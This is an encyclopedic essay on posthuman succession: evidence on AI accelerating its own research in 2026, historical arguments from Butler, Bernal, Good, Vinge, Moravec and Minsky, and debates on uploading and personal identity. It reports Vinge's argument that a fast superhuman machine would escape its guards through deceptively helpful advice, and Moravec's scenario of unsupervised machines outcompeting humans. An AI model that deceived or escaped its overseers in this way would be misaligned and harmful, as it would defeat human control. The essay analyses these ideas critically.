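# Posthuman succession and the continuity of value after a technological singularity

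## What posthuman succession means

Posthuman succession is the possibility that beings descended from humanity, through biology, technology or both, will take its place in history or live beside it as separate lineages. These beings might be distant descendants of people who altered their own genes, minds copied from human brains into computers, or AI systems that were not copied from any human. Victorian writers speculated about machines as the next step in evolution, and in 2025 and 2026 people who build AI argued in public about whether machines ought to inherit the world. People in this debate often use the same words to mean different things, and some of their disagreements disappear once they define their terms.

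### The terms

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point after which machines or enhanced minds improve intelligence so fast that humans can no longer foresee or direct events. The term spread with a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge. The definition sets no fixed speed, so whether a change counts as a singularity depends on humans' ability to predict and direct events as well as on how fast intelligence improves.

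A posthuman is a being that descends from humanity, biologically or technically, and is no longer human. Writers differ on what makes a descendant posthuman. Some look for a large gain in ability, while the philosopher David Roden asks whether the descendant can function outside the human social and technical network. A posthuman would not necessarily be better than its ancestors and could be crueller. It could also live alongside humans.

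A successor is any posthuman or artificial being that takes over a role humans now hold, whether or not humans survive. The roles at issue are large ones, such as governing or deciding what becomes of the planet. Software that does a clerk's filing has succeeded the clerk only in a trivial sense.

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computing hardware. It may be an AI or an upload, which is a mind produced by running a detailed copy of a particular brain.

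These categories overlap but are not the same. Suppose a retired schoolteacher has her brain uploaded, and the upload spends its days talking with her grandchildren. The upload is a digital mind, and many authors would call it posthuman, but it is hardly a successor because it has not taken over any significant role. An automated trading system that came to own most of the world's capital would be a successor even if it had no mind.

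### Replacement, branching and transformation

Succession can take three forms. In replacement, no humans remain. For example, AI systems might take over running the farms and power stations while people stop having children, and the AI systems would continue after the last humans died. In branching, human and posthuman lineages both continue. A few million uploads might settle the outer solar system while everyone else stays on Earth in biological bodies. In transformation, humans themselves become posthuman. This could happen if each generation of parents accepted a few more genetic edits and implants than the last, until their descendants were no longer human by any standard.

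These categories overlap. A complete transformation leaves no humans, so it also meets the definition of replacement. It differs from other kinds of replacement because humans become the successors rather than being displaced by them, and nobody has to die early or go childless. A partial transformation, in which some families refuse the edits, is a case of branching, which may still end in replacement if the posthuman branch wants the land and sunlight. An author who welcomes "posthumanity" with a gradual transformation in mind is therefore not yet arguing for replacement, although opponents often read it that way.

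### Three questions that come apart

Posthuman succession raises three questions: whether successors could exist, whether their existence would preserve or add to what is valuable, and what moral status they would have and the remaining humans would keep. A being has moral status if its interests or rights count for its own sake. Writers on succession often fail to separate these questions, and answering one settles less about the others than it seems to.

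A civilisation of digital minds might feel pain and pleasure, make plans, and care whether they live or die, yet have no goal except arranging pebbles on the beaches of distant planets into heaps that each contain a prime number of pebbles. They would share none of our values, with no use for friendship or music and no curiosity about anything except the heaps. If such minds are possible and have the same moral status as humans, it would be wrong to torture them, but it doesn't follow that anyone should be glad to see them replace us.

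In the reverse case, machines with no conscious experience keep the libraries open, perform Schubert and honour every treaty. Their conduct closely fits human values, but on many views of moral status, switching them off would not wrong them.

Ignoring such cases leads to two bad inferences. The first is that if our successors would be persons, nothing would be lost if they replaced us. This draws a conclusion about value from a premise about moral status. The second is that if they would ruin everything we care about, we may treat them as we please, which draws a conclusion about moral status from a premise about value. Successionism, the view that it would be acceptable or good for AI to take humanity's place, is a claim about value, so defending it requires more than a proof that AI systems can have rights.

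### Three senses of continuity of value

Continuity of value is how far the things worth caring about now still exist, or are still cared about, after succession. People who ask for it may want any of three things.

They may want the same beings to survive, meaning particular people or at least the human species. For example, someone who wants her daughter to live would not be consoled by a world of strangers, however splendid they were.

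They may want their successors to hold the same values. Parents and teachers already hope for something like this, knowing they will not be around to see it. The successors could be made of anything, provided they still care about honesty, knowledge, beauty or whatever else the speaker has in mind. The pebble-heapers care about none of these things.

Or they may want the same amount of good to exist. Whether a succession achieves this depends on what is good. Someone who thinks that pleasure is the only good will find no loss if the pebble-heapers enjoy their work as much as humanity ever did anything. But if friendship is good in itself, its absence makes the same civilisation a catastrophe, even if its members are happy.

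Each kind of continuity can hold without the others. An upload that edits itself until it no longer cares about its old projects may be the same being with different values, though whether an upload is the same being as the person copied is itself disputed. A society of AIs that had learned to love justice from human books would still hold that value after every human had died. Someone who denies that human values are the right ones might think a successor that drops them is making moral progress. On that view, the amount of good could increase because the old values were lost.

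### Where the premise of a singularity stands at the end of 2026

The usual mechanism proposed for a singularity goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently intelligent machine could design a better machine, which could in turn design a better one. This is now called recursive self-improvement. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres can together form the improvement loop, so it need not involve a program that rewrites its own code. It also cautions that AI doing a growing share of research work does not by itself show that the loop sustains itself.

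What would show it? Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give a condition. They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities while all outside inputs, such as human labour and computing power for training, stay fixed. Their central quantity is algorithmic efficiency, which rises as developers need less computing power to train a model of given ability. (By one simple measure, the training needed to match GPT-2, a language model of 2019, fell by a factor of 700 in seven years.) More efficient algorithms affect the pace of further improvement along two paths. Let *a* be the direct percentage change in that pace when efficiency rises by 1%. Let *b* be the percentage gain in AI capabilities from the same 1%, and *c* the percentage gain in the pace of improvement from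 each 1% of extra capability. The acceleration sustains itself if

*a* + *b* × *c* > 1.

If the sum is above 1, the growth rate of efficiency rises as efficiency rises. If it is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If it is below 1, efficiency keeps improving but its growth rate falls, because new ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them. With invented figures of 0.3, 0.5 and 1, the sum is 0.8, so growth slows. If AI became useful enough in research to raise *c* from 1 to 1.6, the sum would be 1.1 and growth would speed up. But *c* can also fall if AI agents lack the judgement to choose good research problems, or if every idea has to wait to be tested on the same computers.

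Cunningham and colleagues then test the condition on real data. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a composite of benchmark scores, and find that each extra point would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% to meet the condition. They estimate that the actual figure since the launch of AI coding agents is around 9%. Over ten points of progress, a 9% return would make research about 2.4 times as productive, compared with about four times for 15%. But they call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and it relies on engineers' reports of their own speed. The return has also been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

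Two weeks later, a group that included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark made a more urgent argument. In the summary of GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, they argue that a few thousand people now do frontier AI research, that automation could add the equivalent of millions more, and that this automated workforce would then help build better successors to itself. They cite what they call preliminary evidence that this loop could overcome diminishing returns and compress years of progress into months or less.

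This conflicts less with the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues than it appears to, because the economists define an intelligence explosion as capabilities going to infinity in finite time, a far stronger event than years of progress in months. They also estimate the loop as it runs today, while Hinton, Bengio and the others ask what happens once AI does all of the research. But a million artificial researchers may get rather less done than one would expect from their number, because they would share one stock of computers for their experiments.

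Newer evidence came in November from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs Cunningham. METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The main result of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is that the company's models have been improving about twice as fast as before. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that benchmark scores have climbed 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR's best guess is that AI's own help accounts for about 80% of the speed-up.

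That result is uncertain for several reasons. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate falls to 1.4 times when METR counts models from all developers, and it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 under other choices of analysis. It concerns well-specified tasks, which are the easiest to measure and perhaps the easiest to improve on. Outsiders cannot check much of it, since METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its staff found most informative. Anthropic employees with access to the best internal model also reported being around twelve times as productive with AI as without it, yet the models were improving only twice as fast. Either the employees misjudged their own productivity, or something other than their labour sets the pace of improvement.

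Even if the pace of progress has doubled, that does not make it self-sustaining. The condition in the economists' model concerns whether progress would keep accelerating if compute stopped growing, whereas METR found only that compute growth had not sped up. People are also still involved in the work. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder whose reply appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), reads METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, though the pace could by default increase further.

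Cotra (2026) draws a stronger conclusion in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for dramatic acceleration, which she summarises as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI plausibly the cause. She argues that the company has already crossed this threshold, and that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound is disputed. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares this with a document from the previous day, in which Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model had not met it.

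How far such a process could run depends partly on how long each generation of AI takes to produce the next. In a mathematical singularity, growth reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that this requires the time for one trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero. For example, if successive generations take six months, three months, six weeks and so on, each half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into a single year, but if every generation takes at least two weeks, no more than twenty-six do.

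The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced on 30 November that the company would wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, and said that AI cannot yet build its successors without human intervention but might be able to soon. If every developer kept to a fixed wait, Ord's condition for infinite growth would fail. A singularity in the sense of events that humans can neither foresee nor direct would still be possible, because a 14-day wait allows 26 generations a year, and AI could advance far beyond human understanding at that rate.

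Whether the singularity has happened depends on which event the word refers to. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes it as the moment when machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Based on METR's evidence, that moment has probably come, at least at one company. But nobody has shown that the acceleration can sustain itself, and humans still direct the work.

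Succession does not require a singularity. Genetic edits that spread through a population over thirty generations would produce posthumans without an intelligence explosion. Succession might also come through a long series of routine administrative decisions, as governments and firms hand one office after another to slowly improving AI systems until few people remember how to do the work. Even in the economists' fizzling case, where the sum stays below 1, algorithms keep improving, and machines may still overtake people later. Slow succession would give humans more time to notice and reverse it, but it would also spread the decision over so many small steps that perhaps no one would ever make it as a whole.

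## Machine descendants and a divided humanity, 1863 to 1999

### Machines bred by their users

Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, made an early case for machine successors in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. Darwin had published *On the Origin of Species* less than four years before. Butler applied its theory of evolution to machines, which he treated as a new kingdom of life descended from the lever. He saw the pocket watch as a smaller, more refined descendant of medieval clocks.

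Butler argued that machines evolve because people keep and improve the useful ones, much as natural selection preserves the animal variants that survive and breed. If one plough turns more soil than another, a farmer buys it, his neighbours copy him, and the workshop builds more of that pattern and then improves it. Nobody intends to create a rival, and the ploughs have no intentions. But with each improvement, people rely on machines a little more, and more people spend their working lives tending them. Butler expected machines eventually to become supreme and humans to hold the position that horses and dogs hold among us.

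He suggested that this might be quite comfortable. Machines would treat people well, as people do their livestock, because they would need humans to fuel them, repair them and build the next generation.

Mutual dependence between people and machines does not settle which is in charge. People in 1863 could hardly have farmed without horses, yet people decided which horses bred. By that test, humans stay in charge of machines as long as they decide which machines get built. Butler writes that the reproduction of machines will always remain in human hands, but a few lines later he grants that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs, since people would like nothing better than a fertile pair of steam engines. The later arguments for machine succession depend on this second possibility.

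The letter ends with a demand that people destroy every machine at once. If readers call this impossible, Butler says, they prove that their servitude has already begun. Butler later included the piece in his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872), according to Osborne's *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*. It is hard to tell how much of the letter he meant, but the joke at the end contains a sensible test: a society still has a choice if it could give the machines up.

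### Bernal's mechanised humans

Butler left the human body unchanged, but the British physicist J. D. Bernal expected humans to turn themselves into machines. Bernal's *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (1929) begins by separating "the future of desire" from "the future of fate", because he wanted to keep his hopes from influencing his predictions.

Bernal began his case for changing the body by arguing that a civilised worker's limbs consume nine-tenths of the energy in food and do little for the mind. He presented the change as a fable because surgery was too young a science for exact prediction. In the fable, an eminent physiologist breaks his neck and must give up either his body or his life. Surgeons keep his brain alive on fresh blood, as experimenters had already done with a dog, and connect its nerves to apparatus that carries signals in and out.

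In Bernal's account, surgery that began as a last resort becomes the normal end of youth. People spend sixty to a hundred and twenty years in ordinary bodies, dancing, writing poetry and falling in love, and then undergo the operation and a period of retraining. Each emerges as a brain in a short rigid cylinder, with an artificial heart and lungs. It sees through telescopes and microscopes, can use distant limbs and sense organs, and lives for between three hundred and a thousand years.

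The next step joins the brains together. Once surgeons can connect a nerve to an electrical device, they can connect it through that device to a cell in someone else's brain, by wire or by radio. Bernal thought people would use the link at first for thinking together and later leave it open permanently. Each brain would keep some individuality, because the connections inside it would be denser than the connections between brains. But members would pass their memories and feelings into a common stock before they died, and newer members would replace them, so the compound mind could be immortal, barring accidents. He also foresaw a division of labour in which some minds would have the job of keeping the others running. (He does not say how anyone would get out of that job.)

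Eventually synthetic parts would replace the brain cells as well. Bernal claimed that this new life would conserve "none of the substance and all of the spirit" of the old.

The claim about spirit is the weakest part of the scheme, and Bernal himself gives reasons to doubt it. Human minds evolved alongside human bodies, and he expects people to make the physical changes before anyone knows how they will affect the mind. He thinks the changes might even wreck the whole organism. Sexual feeling would change beyond recognition, linking minds would impair the ego, and people would call up feelings to suit the task at hand. What humans value might survive these changes, but Bernal gives no argument that it would.

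### What becomes of the unchanged

Bernal knew that most people would find these changes revolting, and he admitted to some distaste of his own. He called the opponents of such changes humanizers and the supporters mechanizers. He thought either side might win, but that the human race might also branch, with one part developing a balanced human life and the other going beyond it. He saw a precedent in evolution, since most fish stayed in the sea when a few left it. He gave his general scheme, or something like it, about an even chance of happening.

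Bernal argued that earlier elites had not split the species because they differed from everyone else only on the surface, so others copied them and the gap closed. Surgery, he thought, would create a real barrier. He imagined scientists, technicians and those who thought like them, perhaps a tenth of the world's people, separating from the rest. The majority, at peace and well fed, might be content to leave them alone as useful fanatics, and by the time they noticed that something terrifying had happened, it would be too late to stop it.

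He saw two obstacles. Science needed talented recruits from the whole population and a growing number of routine workers, and scientists still felt that they belonged to humanity. He expected both to weaken as scientific institutions became rich and independent, most probably under a future Soviet state, and as their members came to identify more with the progress of science than with any class, any nation or the people outside their laboratories.

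Bernal considered two fates for the unchanged humans. If both kinds had to share one world, the better organised would reduce the numbers of the others in self-defence, until they were no longer a serious inconvenience. If the mechanised had already moved into space, they could leave the Earth to the old humanity and regard it with "a curious reverence". The planet might become a human zoo, run so intelligently that its inhabitants would not know they were there for observation and experiment.

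Bernal thought the zoo ought to please both sides. The humanizers would get the good life they asked for, but only for as long as their keepers found them interesting. In a 1968 foreword to a new edition, Bernal wrote that the book's last chapters needed the most alteration.

Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) describes a series of successions rather than one split. Eighteen human species, starting with ours, follow one another over two billion years. Some evolve, and earlier species design others. The Third Men build the Fourth, giant brains that come to dominate their makers. The brains eventually find that intellect alone is not enough and design a Fifth species with bodies. Stapledon acknowledged Bernal's influence in the preface to a later novel, according to SF Encyclopedia's *Bernal, J D*, but in *Last and First Men* the nearly bodiless mind is a mistake that a later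 species has to correct.

### Good's argument and Vinge's additions

Butler and Bernal both expected gradual change. The argument for a sudden one is I. J. Good's. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) puts it in a few sentences, which break down as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
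2. The design of machines is one of these activities.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines.
4. There would then be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. So the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humans need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The first line is a definition, and the second is hard to dispute. The third follows if the machine was the best that humans could build, because something far better than humans at building machines could then build a better one. The fourth also requires each gain in design ability to outrun the growing difficulty of the next design. Good does not state this condition, which Cunningham and colleagues tried to test. The argument also depends on the machine using its ability, or on somebody setting it to work.

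The fifth line shows that Good was not arguing for succession. He opened the paper by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and he wanted it kept under control. He also thought it more likely than not that people would build one in the twentieth century, but no one did.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, argued in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that Good had left out a disturbing consequence of his idea, which was that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He also thought superhuman intelligence might come from any of four sources: a computer that "wakes up", a large network together with its users, an intimate link between a person and a computer, or biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

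Vinge called the human routes "intelligence amplification". He thought they might well be easier than building an AI, because evolution has already solved the hardest problems of making a mind. He had hoped they would also be safer, but decided he could not claim this. One reviewer pointed out that amplifying a few individuals would create a rather sinister elite. A being designed from scratch might turn out kinder than an enhanced person, because humans carry millions of years of evolved rivalry. Bernal's mechanised scientists, who reduce the number of their competitors in self-defence, illustrate the worry.

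He also added a limit on prediction. Humans can run through possibilities in their heads, so they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. He thought that minds that did this much faster would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and that our models of the future would stop working at that point. Science-fiction writers, who try to work out in detail what technology will do, had already begun to feel what he called an opaque wall across the future.

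The limit on prediction cannot be total, because the rest of Vinge's essay predicts minds that exchange thoughts faster than speech allows and that copy, merge and resize themselves. It is more plausible that people might foresee the general direction of a more intelligent agent's actions but not the specific actions, just as a tax office can predict that a company's clever accountants will lower its bill without knowing which scheme they will use.

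Vinge allowed that the singularity might prove technically impossible, in which case computers would level off and nothing would ever "wake up". But he argued that if it can happen, it will, because advances in automation bring such military, economic and artistic advantages that a law against them only ensures that someone else makes them first. He also doubted that a superhuman machine could be confined. If it thought a million times faster than the people guarding it, then over some years of its own time it would find helpful advice to give them that also let it escape. He thought built-in rules would fail too, because rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals.

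### Moravec and Minsky on machines as heirs

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, combined Butler's biology with Good's self-improving machines. In *Mind Children* (1988), he describes humans as products of both their genes and a culture that they increasingly store outside their bodies, in libraries and above all in computers. Culture still needs biological humans to carry it on, but machines do a growing share of the work. Once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of them to the next without human genes, and our DNA, he writes, "will find itself out of a job". Machines would then have reproductive organs of their own, which was Butler's missing step. Moravec also believed that a human mind could move into a machine, so some of humanity's machine descendants might once have been people.

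Moravec kept revising his dates. In 1978 he argued that a crash programme might produce humanlike performance in as little as ten years. *Mind Children* predicted it in ten-thousand-dollar computers in forty years, and a decade later *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (Moravec 1998) predicted it in thousand-dollar computers in another forty. The book that preface introduces, *Robot* (1999), predicts four generations of robots, each lasting ten years, with abilities like those of a lizard, a mouse, a monkey and finally a human. He based the even spacing on the steady growth in computer power. Evolution had taken very uneven periods to make the same steps, and he suspected that his schedule was too fast in the short run and too slow in the long run.

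*Robot* also contains his economic argument. At first robots do all the work and people live well on the proceeds. The Futurist (1999) summarised this stage as a long retirement that could begin by 2050, although Moravec wondered whether humans would end up like animals in a nature preserve, or like pets. In a completely free market, robot industries would compete for matter, energy and space and bid up their prices until people could no longer afford to live. For example, if a robot firm could earn a thousand times as much from a field as a family growing vegetables there, the family could not pay the rent, even if nobody wished them harm. Moravec thought governments could delay this for a while by taxing the robots' output to support people.

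A family that owned its field would have less to fear, since it could sell at an enormous price or refuse to sell. The argument therefore works only if humans lose their property as well as their jobs, or if they face rivals that no human owns or can tax. Moravec had described such rivals in 1995, in remarks recorded by Elon University. A company might set up robot laboratories in space and then go bankrupt, he said, leaving "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife" unsupervised and seeking all the local materials. In another of the remarks, he imagined competition among machines that transform matter itself, and doubted that humanity would survive it for long. These machines need nothing from us, so Butler's reason for expecting kind treatment no longer applies.

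Moravec did not find the prospect sad. Platt's 1995 profile, *Superhumanism*, reports that he expected the robots to love us and asked whether anyone really wants more millennia of the same human soap opera. According to the publisher's description of Moravec's *Robot*, the machines will learn our skills and share our goals and values, so we can regard them as children of our minds and will want them to outdistance us.

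Marvin Minsky (1994), one of the founders of AI research, took up the phrase "mind-children" in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?*, an article for *Scientific American*. Surgeons already replace some failing organs, and Minsky expects that in time they will be able to replace every part of the body and then of the brain. To copy a brain, he argues, engineers would need to replicate only enough of each part's function to reproduce its important effects on the other parts. We would then have made ourselves into machines, so he sees little sense in asking whether machines will replace "us".

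He thought human minds needed the help. Experiments reviewed by the psychologist Thomas Landauer suggested that people learn and retain no more than about two bits per second. At that rate, a person who learned for twelve hours a day for a century would retain about three billion bits, less than a compact disc held in 1994. An artificial brain might also run a million times faster than ours, so half a minute would seem about as long to it as a year does to us.

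But Minsky conflates two kinds of succession. In the first, transformation, a woman replaces her own neurons over many years. She is perhaps still there at the end, and "us and them" may be the wrong way to describe it. In the second, engineers build a new mind that thinks a million times faster than she does, and that mind is separate from her. Minsky uses "mind-children" for both. Later in the article he asks how many of them we should make, what they should know and who should decide, which are questions that make sense only if the mind-children are somebody other than us.

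### From what will happen to what would be good

Of these writers, only Moravec and Minsky clearly welcomed the succession they predicted. Butler predicted it and demanded a war to stop it, though his apparent seriousness should not be taken at face value. Bernal tried to confine himself to prediction but did not always succeed, as when he wrote of "the humanity that counts". Stapledon was writing fiction, and Good wanted a machine that humans could control. Vinge thought a singularity would come if it was possible, but he was not sure he would enjoy it. The best he could ask for was that humans would become their own successors and treat those who stayed behind kindly, and he thought even this would be too strange to fit ordinary ideas of good and evil.

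Predicting that something will happen is not by itself a reason to recommend it, even if it is inevitable. If Vinge is right that competition makes the singularity unavoidable, opposing it may be futile, but the singularity could still be bad, just as people accept that they will die without concluding that death is good for them. Vinge also thinks humans can influence the details, because he compares the singularity to an avalanche that small things can trigger and says that humans are free to set the starting conditions. If so, it matters a great deal which successors would be good, and predicting that there will be successors does not help anyone choose between them.

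Evolution also fails to show that machine successors would be better than humans. Bernal calls normal man an evolutionary dead end and says that mechanical man is more in the true tradition of evolution. An example from Minsky shows the problem with such reasoning. A Mediterranean octopus stops eating after it spawns and starves to death, but if biologists remove a certain gland, it goes on eating and lives twice as long. Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, even if it shortens the animal's life. Minsky sensibly concludes that humans should not accept the lifespan selection gave them. By the same reasoning, winning a competition between humans and machines would not show that the winner was better. The robots that Moravec's bankrupt company leaves behind are extremely successful, but nothing in his account makes them good.

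The comparison of machines to our children is persuasive only if the machines share our values, as the description of *Robot* says they will. Parents do hope that their children will surpass them, but most also hope for decent children, and few would be consoled by the brilliance of a child who mistreated them. Descent alone does little to guarantee shared values, and competition for matter and energy gives the machines no obvious reason to keep them. Later writers developed this worry into formal arguments about selection. Minsky is more careful here than Moravec, since he ends by saying that it is our job to see that the work of evolution does not end in waste, acknowledging that it could.

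Bernal gives a subtler reason to distrust our dislike of the future. He suggests that an educated Athenian might not have thought our civilisation a worthy result of his efforts, yet we do not regard it as a mistake. As people get what they want, they change and come to want something else. This is a good reason not to treat present tastes as final. But almost any successor would approve of itself, including the pebble-heapers described earlier, so its approval cannot show that the change was an improvement. Bernal's point also offers nothing to the people who never changed and now live in the zoo.

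Moravec and Minsky both assume, without defending the claim at length, that what matters most about humanity is its mind, and that a greater mind that carries on our knowledge is therefore a worthy heir. Vinge leans the same way when he says that much of what we value need never be lost, and gives knowledge, memory and thought as examples. One would expect a machine to have all three. Vinge would have found it much harder to offer this reassurance if his list had included friendship or the lives of particular people. Bernal goes further and supposes that the man of the future will have discovered that happiness is not the purpose of life, but he does not say how anyone could discover this.

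## Whether an uploaded or artificial mind could be one of us, from 1984

Minsky hoped that humans could become their own machine successors. That is possible only if a person can survive becoming a machine, which depends on what a person is.

### Organisms and minds

According to animalism, you are a human organism. Organisms exchange much of their matter over a lifetime, so they persist by keeping their internal organisation rather than any fixed set of parts. Animalists disagree about whether you stop existing when you die. You do if you are essentially a living organism, but if being an organism is enough, you continue for a while as a corpse.

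The psychological view is that you are a mind or self, and that you remain the same one over time through mental links such as memory, character and intentions. Suppose machines keep a woman's body alive after she has permanently lost the capacity to remember or experience anything. On the psychological view she no longer exists, while an animalist would say that she does. Suppose instead that surgeons had moved her healthy brain into another body, and that the patient who woke up had her memories and asked for her husband. Many people would say that she had changed bodies, but an animalist would usually say that she had stayed where she was and lost an organ.

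Sauchelli (2025) suggests in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* that many researchers favour animalism because they think the only alternative is to believe in souls or something else supernatural. But the psychological view can be just as scientific, since a mind may depend entirely on physical processes. Its supporters disagree about which mental links count, how many must last, and what must sustain them over time. An upload can't be the person copied if the links have to run through the same brain, but it might be if some other causal chain is enough.

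### Parfit on what matters in survival

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity matters less than people think. His best-known argument concerns fission, a case in which surgeons divide your brain and put each half into a new body, and both patients wake up with your memories and character.

1. The two patients are different people, since one may be in Lima with toothache while the other is asleep in Leeds.
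2. If you were identical to both, they would be identical to each other, so you are not both.
3. Nothing favours one over the other, so you are not just one of them either.
4. But if only one half had survived the operation, you would have lived.
5. Your relation to each patient is the same as it would have been if the other half had failed, and a second success can hardly be as bad as death.

Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, made up of psychological connectedness and continuity. Connectedness means direct links, such as remembering yesterday's dinner or carrying out last week's plan. Continuity means overlapping chains of these links, so a woman of eighty may be continuous with a girl of six whose life she has entirely forgotten. Unlike identity, R can hold between you and two people at once, and connectedness comes in degrees.

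An animalist can say that neither patient is you, because neither is the same organism as you, and still agree that the operation gives you most of what you wanted from staying alive. So deciding what we are does not by itself settle whether anyone should fear being uploaded.

In *Mind Children*, Moravec argues for a "pattern-identity" view, on which a person is the pattern and process at work in a head and body, and the material that supports it is incidental. If the process continues in a computer, so does the person. Moravec therefore holds that a copy would be you, which is a bolder claim than Parfit's view that a copy could give you what matters without being you.

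Moravec's view has a problem because a pattern can have many instances. If two computers ran the same pattern, one person would be in two places, and somebody could switch off one while the other watched. Walker, in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, avoids this by distinguishing types from tokens, as with a novel and a particular copy of it. He argues that uploading loses the token but saves the type, and that saving the type may be worth losing the token. This position is more defensible than Moravec's, but someone told that his type will survive may still want to know what will happen to him.

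### Replacing a brain piece by piece

The philosopher David Chalmers extended Parfit's cases to uploading in *The Singularity* (2010), and published the relevant part separately as *Mind Uploading* (2014). He asks whether an upload would be conscious and, if so, whether it would be the same person as the original. Biological theorists of consciousness think only living tissue can be conscious. Functionalists, including Chalmers, think the right causal organisation is enough, whatever the system is made of.

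His main case is gradual replacement. A tiny robot attaches itself to one neuron, learns to simulate its behaviour and connections, and takes its place. The robots repeat this until no neurons are left. If every replacement does exactly what its neuron did, the patient behaves the same throughout and keeps saying she is conscious.

Her consciousness might vanish suddenly, fade, or remain. If it vanished when the robots replaced some part of her brain, they could replace that part in smaller and smaller steps until her whole conscious life depended on one neuron or less, which Chalmers finds extremely unlikely. If it faded, at some stage she would see in black and white while sincerely praising the red of the sunset. He finds it implausible that anyone who functions normally could be so wrong about her own experience, and concludes that consciousness remains.

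The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything neurons do that matters to thought, which may be false. The fading case is also harder to dismiss than Chalmers allows. The patient would insist that nothing had changed even if her experience had faded, so her report isn't evidence either way. He predicts, perhaps rightly, that partly uploaded friends and relatives will convince most people that they are conscious, but they would be just as convincing if they felt nothing.

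Suppose that consciousness does remain. Chalmers then replaces 1% of the brain of a man called Dave each month for a hundred months:

1. For every month, Dave after that month's replacement is identical to Dave before it.
2. If each stage is identical to the one before, the last is identical to the first.
3. So the fully uploaded system is Dave.

The second premise follows from the logic of identity. A critic will attack the first premise, since the same form of argument would show that a heap of sand is still a heap however many grains are removed. Perhaps survival comes in degrees, and the procedure kills Dave slowly. Chalmers replies that, if so, the ordinary turnover of matter in our brains might be killing us too.

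This reply works against someone who holds the psychological view, but an animalist can answer that the matter Dave's brain takes from food becomes part of the same living organism, while the silicon never does, and by the end no organism is left. So gradual replacement shows that uploading can preserve a person if persons are minds, but whether persons are minds is the point in dispute.

### Copying a brain all at once

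Suppose a scanner records Dave's brain without harming it and a computer runs the copy. Chalmers calls the original man BioDave and the upload DigiDave. Both remember buying Dave's house, but it seems natural that BioDave should go home to it, because he is Dave and DigiDave is a copy.

Destructive copying leaves only the upload. Technicians freeze the brain, cut it into thin layers, record the neurons and connections in each, and load the results into a computer. According to the duplication objection, a person cannot survive this. If Dave's upload, DigiDave, is not Dave when the original lives, it is hard to see how destroying the original could make DigiDave Dave. The upload is the same in both cases, and only the fate of the original body differs.

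One reply is a closest-continuer theory, on which Dave survives as whatever later being is most closely related to him. That is BioDave if BioDave exists, and DigiDave otherwise. But then the upload could wake up, feel sure that he was Dave, and be wrong only because a technician elsewhere had forgotten to destroy the original brain. Another reply treats the case as fission, so that Dave survives as both without being identical to either. Chalmers thinks this is the optimist's best answer, though both survivors would then have a claim to Dave's house.

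The objection therefore counts heavily against Moravec's claim that a copy is you, but hardly at all against Parfit's claim that a copy gives you what matters. Gradual replacement usually avoids the objection because there is never a second Dave. But if the robots copied each neuron and left the original in place, there would be a second Dave, and the objection would apply.

Chalmers also gives an argument that a person could survive destructive uploading. If Dave can survive replacement over a hundred months, he can presumably survive it over a few hours, then minutes, then seconds. Instant destructive copying is the limit of this series, and it is hard to say why he would die only at that point. A pessimist can answer that the intermediate stages preserve his identity. A ship remains the same ship when shipwrights replace its planks one at a time, but if they build a duplicate from scratch,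 they have made another. Chalmers leans towards optimism about destructive uploading but says he would hesitate to undergo it. He is reasonably confident that people could survive gradual uploading.

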